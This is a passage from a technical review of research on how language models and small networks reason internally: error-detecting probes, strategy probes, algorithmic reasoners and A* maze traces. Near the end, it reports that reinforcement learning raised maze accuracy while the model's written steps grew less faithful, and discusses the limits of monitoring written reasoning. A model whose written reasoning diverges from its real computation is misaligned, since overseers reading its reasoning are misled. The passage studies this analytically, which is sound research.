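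To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.481 for wrong solutions and 0.278 for right ones. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B, at 0.502 for wrong solutions and 0.454 for right ones. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had the higher average error score, but the difference was not statistically significant and only 14 problems were usable. This is reasonable evidence that, in some models, the probe detects more than difficulty by the end of a trace. The comparison does not test the first-step result, because it used the probe for finished traces.

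The strength of the signal is uncertain too. For finished traces from the 3B model, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 problems but 0.800 in a comparison of positions within 89 traces. Its claim that the first step captures 98% of full performance is based on the lower figure. The share would be 83% with the higher one.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of putting the signal to use:

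| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's error direction while the model writes | Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 points |
| Sample 12 solutions and keep the one with the lowest error score | 62% correct for the 3B model, against 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote |
| Ask the model to try again | Accuracy fell by 3 points when it always retried |
| Blend in activations from a correct solution in equal parts | The 3B model fell from 65% to 0% |

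They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The experiments support only part of this. Picking a solution and asking for a retry test whether the score is useful, without changing the stored signal. The collapse after blending activations suggests that the network could not continue from the mixture, since activations from one solution need not fit the text of another.

One result, however, suggests that the signal may matter. On problems with both right and wrong solutions, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All of that model's scores in this test are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests a sample of 15 problems and an improvement on two of them. That sample is too small to show whether the signal matters. Nobody has yet shown that these models use it.

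One possible reason the probe failed to pick the best of 12 solutions is that it mostly detects how difficult a problem is. Such a probe will rank solutions to easy problems above solutions to hard ones, so it can have a high AUROC across a benchmark. But it will give 12 attempts at the same problem similar scores, so it will be little help in choosing among them.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

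A probe might be more useful if it could show where a solution went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They collected 144,000 reasoning traces from each model on 35,854 difficult mathematics problems. They cut off the wrong traces at various steps and had the model finish the reasoning several times from each step. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the model's chance of solving the problem from that step.

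A single bad estimate doesn't mean that all is lost, because the model may recover later. The researchers therefore take, for each step, the highest success rate at that step or any later one. An invented trace with eight continuations from each step shows how this works:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest rate from here on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

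The reasoning fails at the first step where the bottom row is 0.1 or less. In this example that is step 4, even though no continuation from step 2 succeeded. If the value is already that low at step 0, before any reasoning, the paper calls the trace a capability gap. If it never falls that low, the trace is a near miss, and another attempt may well succeed. The remaining traces, including this one, go wrong partway through, and this report calls them "derailed" (the paper's term is PIT). Capability gaps made up a little over half of all wrong traces.

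Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. They compared it with a classifier that used only 11 features of the written trace, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were. This text baseline reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. They had decided beforehand that a probe must beat the best text baseline by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, so the probe failed their test.

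The probe would have passed if it had been compared with a simpler, linear classifier on the same 11 text features. That classifier scored 0.755 on the smaller model and 0.738 on the larger, about 0.06 and 0.07 below the probe. The activations still seem to add something, since combining the probe's score with the text features raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. But much of what looks like hidden knowledge of errors is available from the style of the writing.

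The probe also caught some kinds of failure much better than others. On the 8B model, it gave at least an even chance of being right to 82% of derailed traces and 80% of capability gaps, but to only 47% of near misses. This ordering depends on how the researcher trains the probe, so it doesn't establish that the model itself is internally more confident when it has gone irretrievably wrong. A second probe on the same activations, trained on the success rates of continuations instead of only on final answers, put derailed traces and near misses in the opposite order. The probability that a derailed trace scored higher than a near miss was 0.76 with the first probe and 0.40 with the second. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

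The baseline for finding the derailing step was a rule that uses only the length of the trace. Derailing steps typically come about 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so the rule multiplies the number of the last step by a fixed fraction. For a trace with steps numbered 0 to 20 and a fraction of 0.7, the rule gives step 14, which counts as a hit if the true step is between 12 and 16.

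On the 4B model, a probe trained to predict the step had an average hit rate of 46.3% over five runs, while the length rule scored 46.9% on the same 2,289 traces. A second set of five runs, with slightly different training, did no better, and the probe did not beat the rule in any of the ten runs. A different probe on the 8B model scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. In the 21-step example, a step chosen at random would be a hit at most 24% of the time, so without the length rule for comparison, a 46% hit rate could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model internally represents its fatal mistake.

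A better method might still detect the derailing step. The average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups but showed no clear advantage in the other. The labels are noisy, since each depends on between 4 and 16 continuations per step, and because of an indexing problem the stored activations often came from slightly earlier in the trace than intended. Accuracy also depends on the form of the input. When the researchers tried to separate capability gaps from derailed traces on the 8B model, a classifier on ordinary activations scored 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline without activations. The same classifier scored 0.721 on the output of a transcoder, a network that approximates part of a layer using a large number of mostly inactive features. The researchers might have concluded that the information was missing if they had tried only the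 ordinary activations.

### Predicting a strategy before it appears

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) probe for the method a model will use, on a task where the method is easy to see. The model receives an output string of digits and the code of the function that produced it, and must find several inputs that give that output. One such function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, ignoring the sign and treating the first digit as the one after the last. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so the model can directly write 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. If the model instead writes down whole strings and tests each one, it is using enumeration.

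Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding correct inputs and giving no guidance on method. The single-task version, Mono, was trained only on functions where several inputs can give the same output. Half of the training tasks for the other version, Mixed, used functions with exactly one input for every output. Both versions solved about 91–92% of ordinary test problems with functions absent from training.

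The versions differed on harder problems, which asked for more solutions, used longer strings or did both. The hardest set used functions whose inputs and outputs have different lengths. These are the averages over three training runs on that set:

| | Mono | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Solutions using derivation | 48.3% | 93.3% |

Mono derived its answers on 85% of ordinary problems, so it had learned the better strategy but often failed to use it. In most of its failures, it guessed repeatedly until it reached the token limit. The two versions would have scored equally on a benchmark made only of ordinary problems.

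This is probably because enumeration rarely succeeds on functions with a single valid input. For a five-digit output, only one string in 100,000 is right, so nearly all the rewards go to derivation. Two other changes that made guessing less effective, a shorter response limit and extra restrictions on the digits, also raised the share of derivation. Training Mono on a wider variety of its original kind of function did not. However, deriving answers more often did not ensure a higher score. A version with three single-input tasks for every multiple-input one derived its answers most often but scored lower than the even mixture, partly because it made more errors in carrying out the method. Mixed still failed almost four-fifths of the hardest problems. The main comparison also uses only one base model.

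Pang and Wang then asked how early the strategy can be detected in the activations. They used another language model to label each trace as derivation or enumeration, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 traces. They trained probes at layer 21 of 28, at positions from the marker that opens the reasoning to 1,500 tokens after it.

A fair test has to account for the model guessing more often on some functions than on others. Suppose there are 100 traces for each of two functions, and the model derives in 76 traces for the first function and 24 for the second, and enumerates in the rest. A probe that detects only the function could always predict derivation for the first and enumeration for the second. It would correctly label 76 of the 100 derivations and 76 of the 100 enumerations, for a balanced accuracy of 76%, without using any other information about the individual traces.

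To find out how much a probe can achieve in this way, researchers shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and record its score, which is called the null. The null depends on which traces can swap labels. If any traces can swap, the link between function and strategy disappears and the null is 50%. If only traces for the same function can swap, the link remains and the null is still 76%. Pang and Wang report the null at the start of the reasoning for three kinds of shuffling. The last column below compares each null with an invented probe score of 84%.

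| Labels shuffled | Clues that remain | Null | Lead of an 84% probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across all traces | None | 50% | 34 points |
| Within each test set | The test set | 65% | 19 points |
| Within each function in each test set | The function and the test set | 76% | 8 points |

The same 84% accuracy looks impressive in the first row and modest in the last. Shuffling across all traces only tests whether a probe does better than chance. The probe for reasoning types could therefore pass with 100% accuracy even if it had only learned to identify the dataset. Pang and Wang used the strictest version of the shuffling test.

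Even against this null, the probe could predict Mono's strategy at the very start of the reasoning (p < 0.001), before the model had written anything about the function. It could predict Mixed's strategy reliably only after the part of the trace that analyses the function. Pang and Wang suggest that Mono's behaviour may already be selected when it starts a problem, while Mixed's depends more on the problem itself.

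This fits the difference in results, but other explanations are possible. Within one function and test set, problems still differ in string length and the number of answers required. If Mono tends to guess when strings are long, a probe could predict its strategy from length, and the strict null would not rule this out. Mixed also enumerates much less often, which gives the probe fewer examples of enumeration to learn from and makes a real signal harder to detect. The probe shows that information available at the start predicts the strategy, but it does not show whether anything resembling a decision has taken place by then.

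### Controls and the errors they catch

The weaknesses in these experiments point to six controls. Each deals with a different mistake, so passing one is no substitute for another.

| Control | What researchers do | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight model | Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network | Crediting training with information that any network would carry over from its input |
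| Shuffled labels | Shuffle within groups that share a known clue, then retrain the probe | Mistaking luck, or a clue shared by the group, for information about a single case |
| Matched format | Give every class the same source, layout and length | Detecting the dataset instead of the property |
| Text-only baseline | Train a strong classifier on the text without any activations | Calling information hidden when the writing already reveals it |
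| New distribution | Test the probe on problems of a kind it was not trained on | Mistaking a pattern in one set of problems for a general one |
| Intervention | Change the activations and compare the effect with random changes of equal size | Assuming that the model uses whatever it contains |

The random-weight model matters most for claims about what training did. An untrained network still mixes the words of a prompt together, so a probe might well distinguish a logic passage from a science question in a random copy of Qwen3-14B. If it scored 95% there, training would account for little of the 100% accuracy. The control is harder to run for a strategy probe, because an untrained network writes no solutions. Researchers would have to run the trained model's traces through the untrained network and keep the original labels. This would show how much of the strategy a probe can recover from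 the words without any learned computation.

Matching the format across reasoning types is better than trying to subtract its effects afterwards, because no statistical correction can separate dataset from reasoning type when the two coincide exactly. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which deductive, inductive and abductive problems share the same layout, number of options and vocabulary. They also suggest comparing types of reasoning within a single dataset.

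At a minimum, testing a probe on new material means keeping all solutions to a problem together in either the training set or the test set. When Subhnil and colleagues split the data by trace instead, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with the training set. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, but on the 4B model, the gap between its miss rates for derailed traces and near misses, adjusted for length and difficulty, rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points. A stricter test would leave a whole category of problem out of the training set. Pang and Wang's probe was trained on examples of all six test functions, so a natural next step would be to train it on five and test it on the sixth.

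An intervention is convincing only if it tests a specific prediction. If Mono settles on enumeration at the start, adding a vector for derivation at that point should make it derive more often than adding random vectors of the same size does. The test needs enough problems to detect a moderate effect. A rise in accuracy alone would be less informative, because any disturbance could raise accuracy by giving the model a second chance at the problem.

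## Networks trained on the recorded steps of an algorithm

Researchers who probe a language model's reasoning usually have no record of the steps it should take. Classical algorithms provide one, because a program can log every step as it runs. Researchers can train a network on the log, then compare its internal states, or the steps it writes, with the logged steps. The networks are small and the problems artificial, but a program can check whether a step is correct.

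### Hints in the CLRS benchmark

The CLRS benchmark covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including ones for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. It represents every problem as a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and supplies labels, called hints, for each algorithm's intermediate steps. For bubble sort, which compares and swaps pairs of numbers, a hint gives the current order of the list and the two positions to compare next.

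The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest route from a source to every other node. At each step it updates the distance d of each node v by looking at its neighbours u:

new d(v) = min( old d(v), smallest value of old d(u) + length of the edge from u to v )

Suppose the edge from S to A has length 0.2, the edge from A to B has length 0.3, and the edge from S to B has length 0.9. The hints are the rows of this table, and the final answer is the set of pointers in the last row, each pointing to the previous node on the shortest route.

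| Step | Distance to A | Distance to B | Pointer from A | Pointer from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | none | none |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | S | S |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | S | A |

The usual network for this benchmark has three parts. An encoder turns the current state into vectors, a processor updates them, and a decoder produces the next hint, which becomes input for the next step. The processor is normally a graph neural network, which updates each node's vector by combining messages from its neighbours, often by keeping the largest value. Bellman-Ford also keeps one extreme value from the neighbours, so one round of messages can carry out one step of the algorithm. With hint supervision, the training loss penalises errors in every hint as well as in the final answer. In the usual set-up, the training problems have at most 16 nodes and the test problems have 64.

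Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, got better scores on 14 of 18 tasks when they trained a network without hints, the recorded steps of an algorithm. The network still produced an intermediate result at each step and fed it back in, but it was not trained to match the recorded results. For some tasks, they also trained it to give similar representations to inputs that require the same steps. For example, any comparison-based sorting method performs the same steps on the lists 3, 1, 2 and 30, 7, 12, because their elements are in the same relative order. This extra training raised the sorting score from 90.7% to 98.7%. Ordinary hint supervision scored 32–80%, depending on which sorting algorithm supplied the hints.

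Hints can still help when training uses them differently. The Hint-ReLIC method trains the network to ignore parts of the input that don't matter at a given step. A network trained this way scored 72% on the Floyd-Warshall shortest-path algorithm, compared with 42% for the network without hints.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also compared what the networks did between input and answer. On insertion sort, the network without hints had almost all its final pointers after the first few steps, which suggests it was sorting the numbers in parallel. The network with hints changed its pointers more gradually, in roughly the order of the real algorithm. But when the researchers applied the hint-trained network's answer decoder to its intermediate states, the results matched the final answer poorly. The researchers suggest the network may have learned the hints and the answer as two partly separate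 tasks. If so, even accurate intermediate steps would be weak evidence of how a network reaches its answer.

### Looking at the hidden states

Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, examined the hidden states of a simplified graph network trained on Bellman-Ford. Each state had 128 dimensions, but three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation between steps and problems. If the variation had been spread evenly, three directions would have accounted for 2.3%.

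They then tested whether the states reflected the algorithm's choices or only the numbers in the problem. Bellman-Ford makes the same choices if each node is assigned a number k and each edge length w(u,v) is replaced with w(u,v) + k(u) − k(v). In the example above, if k is 0.1 for A and 0 for the other nodes, the edge from S to A shrinks to 0.1 and the edge from A to B grows to 0.4, but the route through A still totals 0.5 and is still shorter than the direct edge. When graphs were grouped by this relation, their hidden states formed clearly separate clusters, which is good evidence that the network had organised its states by the course of the computation.

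It is less clear how the network used the directions along which each cluster varied. Adding noise along them reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 88.6%, while random noise reduced it only to 93.2%, but the margins of error were about as large as the difference. Removing the direction for the nearest cluster reduced accuracy to 63.5%, but removing an average of all the directions, the researchers' control, reduced it to 5.2%. The drop to 63.5% therefore can't show that the nearest cluster's direction had a special role.

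Nearly every node that the network left with a wrong final pointer had held the right one at an earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had it. Bellman-Ford never replaces a correct pointer with a wrong one. The errors usually occurred when two routes were almost equally long. Mirjanić and colleagues attribute them to the rule that keeps only the largest message, because training then adjusts only the winning route, even if the choice was close to random. The network also failed on distances longer than those that were common in training. When it predicted a distance above 1.5, the pointer was always wrong.

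These findings led to two repairs: blending messages of similar size instead of keeping only the largest, and shrinking the hidden states slightly at every step. The benefit was modest. On a stronger network, blending beat the original on 15 of the 30 tasks. The stronger network's hidden states had a similar structure, but it did not share the weakness on long distances, so a flaw that looks like a general limit of such networks may be specific to one design.

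Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, worked on the encoder instead. They also trained it to store the current state in a form from which another decoder could rebuild it. In another version, they hid some hints and trained the encoder to infer them from the rest. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must be one the search is still exploring. The average score over all 30 tasks rose from 83.6% to 87.1% with reconstruction and to 88.4% with hidden hints, though the 88.4% figure uses the best of five settings for how much to hide.

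They describe the new representations as richer, but they infer this from the score. They also gave the encoder its own graph network, and when they kept the old linear encoder, reconstruction helped only marginally and only on some tasks. Probing the old and new encoders for quantities such as the finishing time would test more directly whether the new representations are richer.

### Writing the search out as text

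A transformer can also learn an algorithm's steps as text. Searchformer and Stream of Search (both 2024) trained transformers on written records of searches, followed by the solutions. Both reported how well the models solved problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether the written searches were correct, and whether their correctness affected how well the models solved problems.

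Their models learned to find routes through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid from records of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of moves taken to reach the cell from the start, and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. The estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f, moves it to a closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

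A tiny maze shows how the record works.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | wall | start | wall | goal |
| **y = 1** | free | free | free | free |

The trace has one line for each cell added to the open list ("create") and one for each cell moved to the closed list ("close"). Each line gives the cell's coordinates, x and y, and its two costs, g and h, with a "c" before each cost.

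| Valid trace | f | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | create 1 0 c0 c2 |
| close 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | close 1 0 c0 c2 |
| create 1 1 c1 c3 | 4 | create 1 1 c1 c3 |
| close 1 1 c1 c3 | 4 | close 1 1 c1 c3 |
| create 0 1 c2 c4 | 6 | create 0 1 c2 c4 |
| create 2 1 c2 c2 | 4 | *(line missing)* |
| close 2 1 c2 c2 | 4 | close 2 1 c2 c2 *(error)* |
| create 3 1 c3 c1 | 4 | create 3 1 c3 c1 |
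| close 3 1 c3 c1 | 4 | close 3 1 c3 c1 |
| create 3 0 c4 c0 | 4 | create 3 0 c4 c0 |
| close 3 0 c4 c0 | 4 | close 3 0 c4 c0 |

After closing (1,1), the algorithm can go to (0,1), which has a score of 6, or (2,1), which has a score of 4. It goes to (2,1) and never explores (0,1). The invalid trace follows the same route but closes (2,1) without first adding it to the open list. Both traces could come before the same correct plan.

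Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that replays each trace line by line. It rejects a trace that is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell twice or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. A single error invalidates the whole trace, even one thousands of tokens long. The researchers did not check whether traces or plans were optimal. A trace could also close (0,1) before (2,1) in the tiny maze without breaking these rules, although A\* would not do that.

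### Correct traces, swapped traces and no traces

The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, but started from random weights. Reducing the vocabulary to 944 tokens brought their size down to about 380 million parameters. The researchers trained each model on 500,000 mazes of one type and tested it on 1,000 of each of five types. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first generators make mazes without loops, with exactly one route between any two cells. The drunkard's walk makes caves with open chambers and loops, and the Searchformer-style generator turns 30–50% of the cells into walls at random.

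Some models were trained on correct traces followed by the plan, some on swapped traces followed by the plan, and some on plans alone. In the swapped data, each maze kept its own correct plan but came with the A\* trace of a different maze. Each row of this table is a type of test maze, and each column is a model, named by its training mazes and traces. The first number is the percentage of plans that were correct, and the number in brackets is the percentage of those correct plans that came with a valid trace.

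| Test mazes | Wilson, plan only | Wilson, correct | Wilson, swapped | Searchformer-style, correct | Searchformer-style, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
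| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

Training on traces greatly improved performance on Wilson mazes, and traces swapped in from other mazes helped as much as the correct ones. Among the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the one trained on swapped traces scored much higher than the others. It still scored higher when the researchers repeated the training from different random weights, and reshuffling the traces gave similar scores.

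Valmeekam and colleagues first conclude from these results that a correct plan and a valid trace are only loosely connected. If the link were reliable, they argue, the numbers in brackets would all be 100. Their published counts imply a closer link, at least for the Wilson model trained on correct traces. Over its 5,000 test mazes, about 96% of the correct plans came with a valid trace, compared with fewer than 2% of the wrong plans. Part of this link arises because the validator rejects traces that disagree with the plan. But even if every trace rejected for that reason had been valid and followed by a wrong plan, only about 16% of the wrong plans would have come with a valid trace.

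The link between correct plans and valid traces weakens on harder problems. A model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces. The performance of a network that had fully learned A\* would depend less on the length of the search.

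The second claim is that a trace's meaning isn't what makes it useful. The swapped models are strong evidence that a trace can help without describing the problem, but weaker evidence that meaning has no value, because correct traces are also harder to write. The model has to write a long record, with every coordinate and total in order, before it can give the plan. For the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces, 31% of all responses contained a formatting error, compared with 4.5% for the swapped version. Some models kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid answer. The swapped model can write any well-formed trace before its plan, so it may have done better partly because its writing task was easier. Shorter correct traces might do better than either.

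The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered as that share neared 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This is plausible, since a model trained on a mixture has no reliable signal of whether the trace it has just generated describes the maze it was given.

### Reinforcement learning and trace length

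Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO. These are the results for each model on new mazes of the type it had trained on:

| Model | Correct plans before | Correct plans after | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97–98% throughout |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% throughout |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | fell from 81.1% to 43.4% |
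| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% throughout |

The third row matters most for interpreting benchmark scores, because accuracy rose by 33 points while the model's written steps became much less faithful to the algorithm. A reward based only on the final answer would allow this, since it also reinforces illegal steps when the final answer is correct.

The type of error changed too. Across all five maze types, the share of this model's responses whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. This is the mistake in the tiny maze above, where the missing line made no difference to the route. The model may have learned to leave out bookkeeping it didn't need, or its traces may no longer correspond to the maze. The validator can't distinguish between these explanations because it stops at the first error. Counting how many cells of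 the final route appear in order in each invalid trace would help to tell them apart.

The last experiment tested whether the Wilson model produces longer traces for harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the real A\* trace and found almost no linear correlation with the length of the model's traces over all maze types (0.008). They conclude that trace length is largely unrelated to difficulty, although people often take a longer trace as a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem.

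On Wilson mazes alone, however, the rank correlation was 0.98, so harder mazes almost always had longer traces. The linear correlation was only 0.40, possibly because a few traces ran far too long. On Searchformer-style mazes, both correlations were 0.02. In a related test on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, the model solved five and often wrote until it reached its length limit. Trace length therefore tracked difficulty only on familiar problems, so a user who sees a very long trace can't tell whether the problem is hard or just unfamiliar to the model.

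### A pre-trained model gives a different picture

Training from scratch makes the experiment clean, but ordinary language models meet mazes, coordinates and perhaps A\* itself before any reasoning training. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pre-trained model of 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 Wilson mazes and traces written in structured English. These are the percentages of correct plans:

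| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plan only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The meaning of the trace seems to have mattered in these results. Correct traces beat swapped ones on every maze type, by 23 points on depth-first mazes, and their validity was 100% on all three types without loops. The swapped traces probably did little or nothing, since plans alone brought a larger gain on four of the five types. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces still brought a large gain over the untrained model.

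The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary and suggest that the model may already have been trained on mazes and needed only to learn the answer format. But of their tests, this one most resembles how developers train reasoning models, and it gives the least support to the idea that a trace's meaning doesn't matter.

### How small transformers find paths

The validator checks only what a model writes. Studies of smaller transformers show how a network can find paths internally, and some of the findings are directly relevant to how an invalid trace could be useful.

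In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes. The model received a shuffled list of edges, a goal and the root, and had to write the path from root to goal with no intermediate reasoning. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9 and the goal is 9. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for 7 also records that 4 leads there. A linear probe could barely recover the edges from these positions before the first layer and recovered them perfectly after it. The model also copies the goal to the position where it will write the next node. Layer 2 then finds the edge that ends at 9 and copies 7 to that position, layer 3 copies 4, and layer 4 copies 1. The model is at node 1, so the next node must be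 4. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining.

To test whether the attention head in one layer writes only the node at the relevant distance above the goal, they replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. If the head writes only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept almost all of its performance.

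Six layers can climb only five edges this way, so for longer paths the model also runs backward chaining at other positions, whose tokens are punctuation or repeat information already stored elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. The model builds up a piece of a path at each one, and the last layers join the pieces. A probe recovered the expected pieces with an F1 score of 93% (F1 balances missed items against false ones). Replacing the registers' activations with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five and a clear effect beyond that. When backward chaining fails even with the registers, the model favours neighbouring nodes that aren't dead ends. It therefore reaches its score of 99.7% using both an algorithm and a fallback rule, and the score alone doesn't show how often it uses each.

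Trees are an easy case because they contain only one path to each node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used graphs whose paths may branch and rejoin, and asked the model for the next node on a path to the goal. They traced its computation without assuming an algorithm in advance, by changing individual attention weights and inputs and recording which changes affected the answer. They found that the model works on all nodes at once. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 is reachable from 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. The search distance can grow exponentially with the number of layers, whereas backward chaining gains one edge per layer.

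Whether a model learned this method depended heavily on the training data. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually only a step or two away, and models trained on them did badly on longer searches. A model trained on an even mixture of search lengths, designed to make shortcuts useless, was almost perfect. But larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs were still harder.

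Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain this sensitivity mathematically. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, or 9 for two layers. A graph's diameter is the number of steps between the two nodes farthest apart. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the model towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs with larger diameters pushes it towards a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. In their experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training graphs were kept within the limit.

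*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out its steps, and that the skill carries over to new trees. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) extends the theory to depth-first search on general directed graphs, where the model has to remember visited nodes and back out of dead ends. These proofs show that a transformer can learn to carry out the search it writes, but not that every model trained on written search steps will do so.

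### What an invalid trace could still be doing

A meaningless trace might help by giving the model places to store parts of the solution, as the register tokens do even though their text has no bearing on the answer. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found something similar in two transformers that solve mazes of up to 7 by 7 cells. Both models gather information about the two cells of each open connection at the semicolon that follows them in the input. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. Switching a feature on could make a model choose a route as if the maze had an extra opening, though switching one off worked less well.

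The two models solved similar shares of mazes (96.6% and 94.3%) but stored the connections differently. One used a single feature for each connection, while the other combined a connection-specific feature with a general one for the semicolon. This may explain why earlier attempts to change such a model along a single direction failed.

Two explanations fit the scores. One is that a swapped trace works in the same way as the semicolons. The words describe another maze, but the model computes a new vector at every position and can draw on the real maze each time. A 2,000-token trace would give it 2,000 more places to store partial routes. The other explanation is that a model with random starting weights learns from any maze's traces which cells are next to each other and how distances add up. The pre-trained model had probably learned much of this already, which would explain why swapped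 traces helped it so little.

An invalid trace would show only that the text isn't a legal run of A\*. Valmeekam and colleagues go further and advise against relying on written reasoning for safety monitoring in critical settings. Their experiment with mismatched traces supports part of that advice, since it shows that a model can write a well-formed trace unrelated to its problem and still answer correctly. But ordinary reasoning models aren't trained on mismatched traces from the start, as those models were. The drop in trace validity under GRPO is a more relevant warning, because that model had learned only from correct traces.

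Two experiments could help distinguish between the explanations for the swapped traces. The first would train a model on filler text as long as the traces, which would keep the extra positions but remove anything the model could learn about the grid from the text. The second would leave the text of a swapped trace unchanged and replace the activations at its positions with those from a run on a different maze. If the plan then changed, those positions must have been carrying information about the real maze.

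## Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

The maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues learned from written records of a search. Networks that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, get no such records, yet some play well without the help of a search program. Their good play could come from looking ahead, which means working out later moves before choosing the next one, or from having learned which moves tend to be good when certain patterns are on the board.

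### How tree search shapes Leela's training

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. The network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search visits a move more often if the policy favours it or if it leads to positions with a good predicted value. Leela then plays the move with the most visits.

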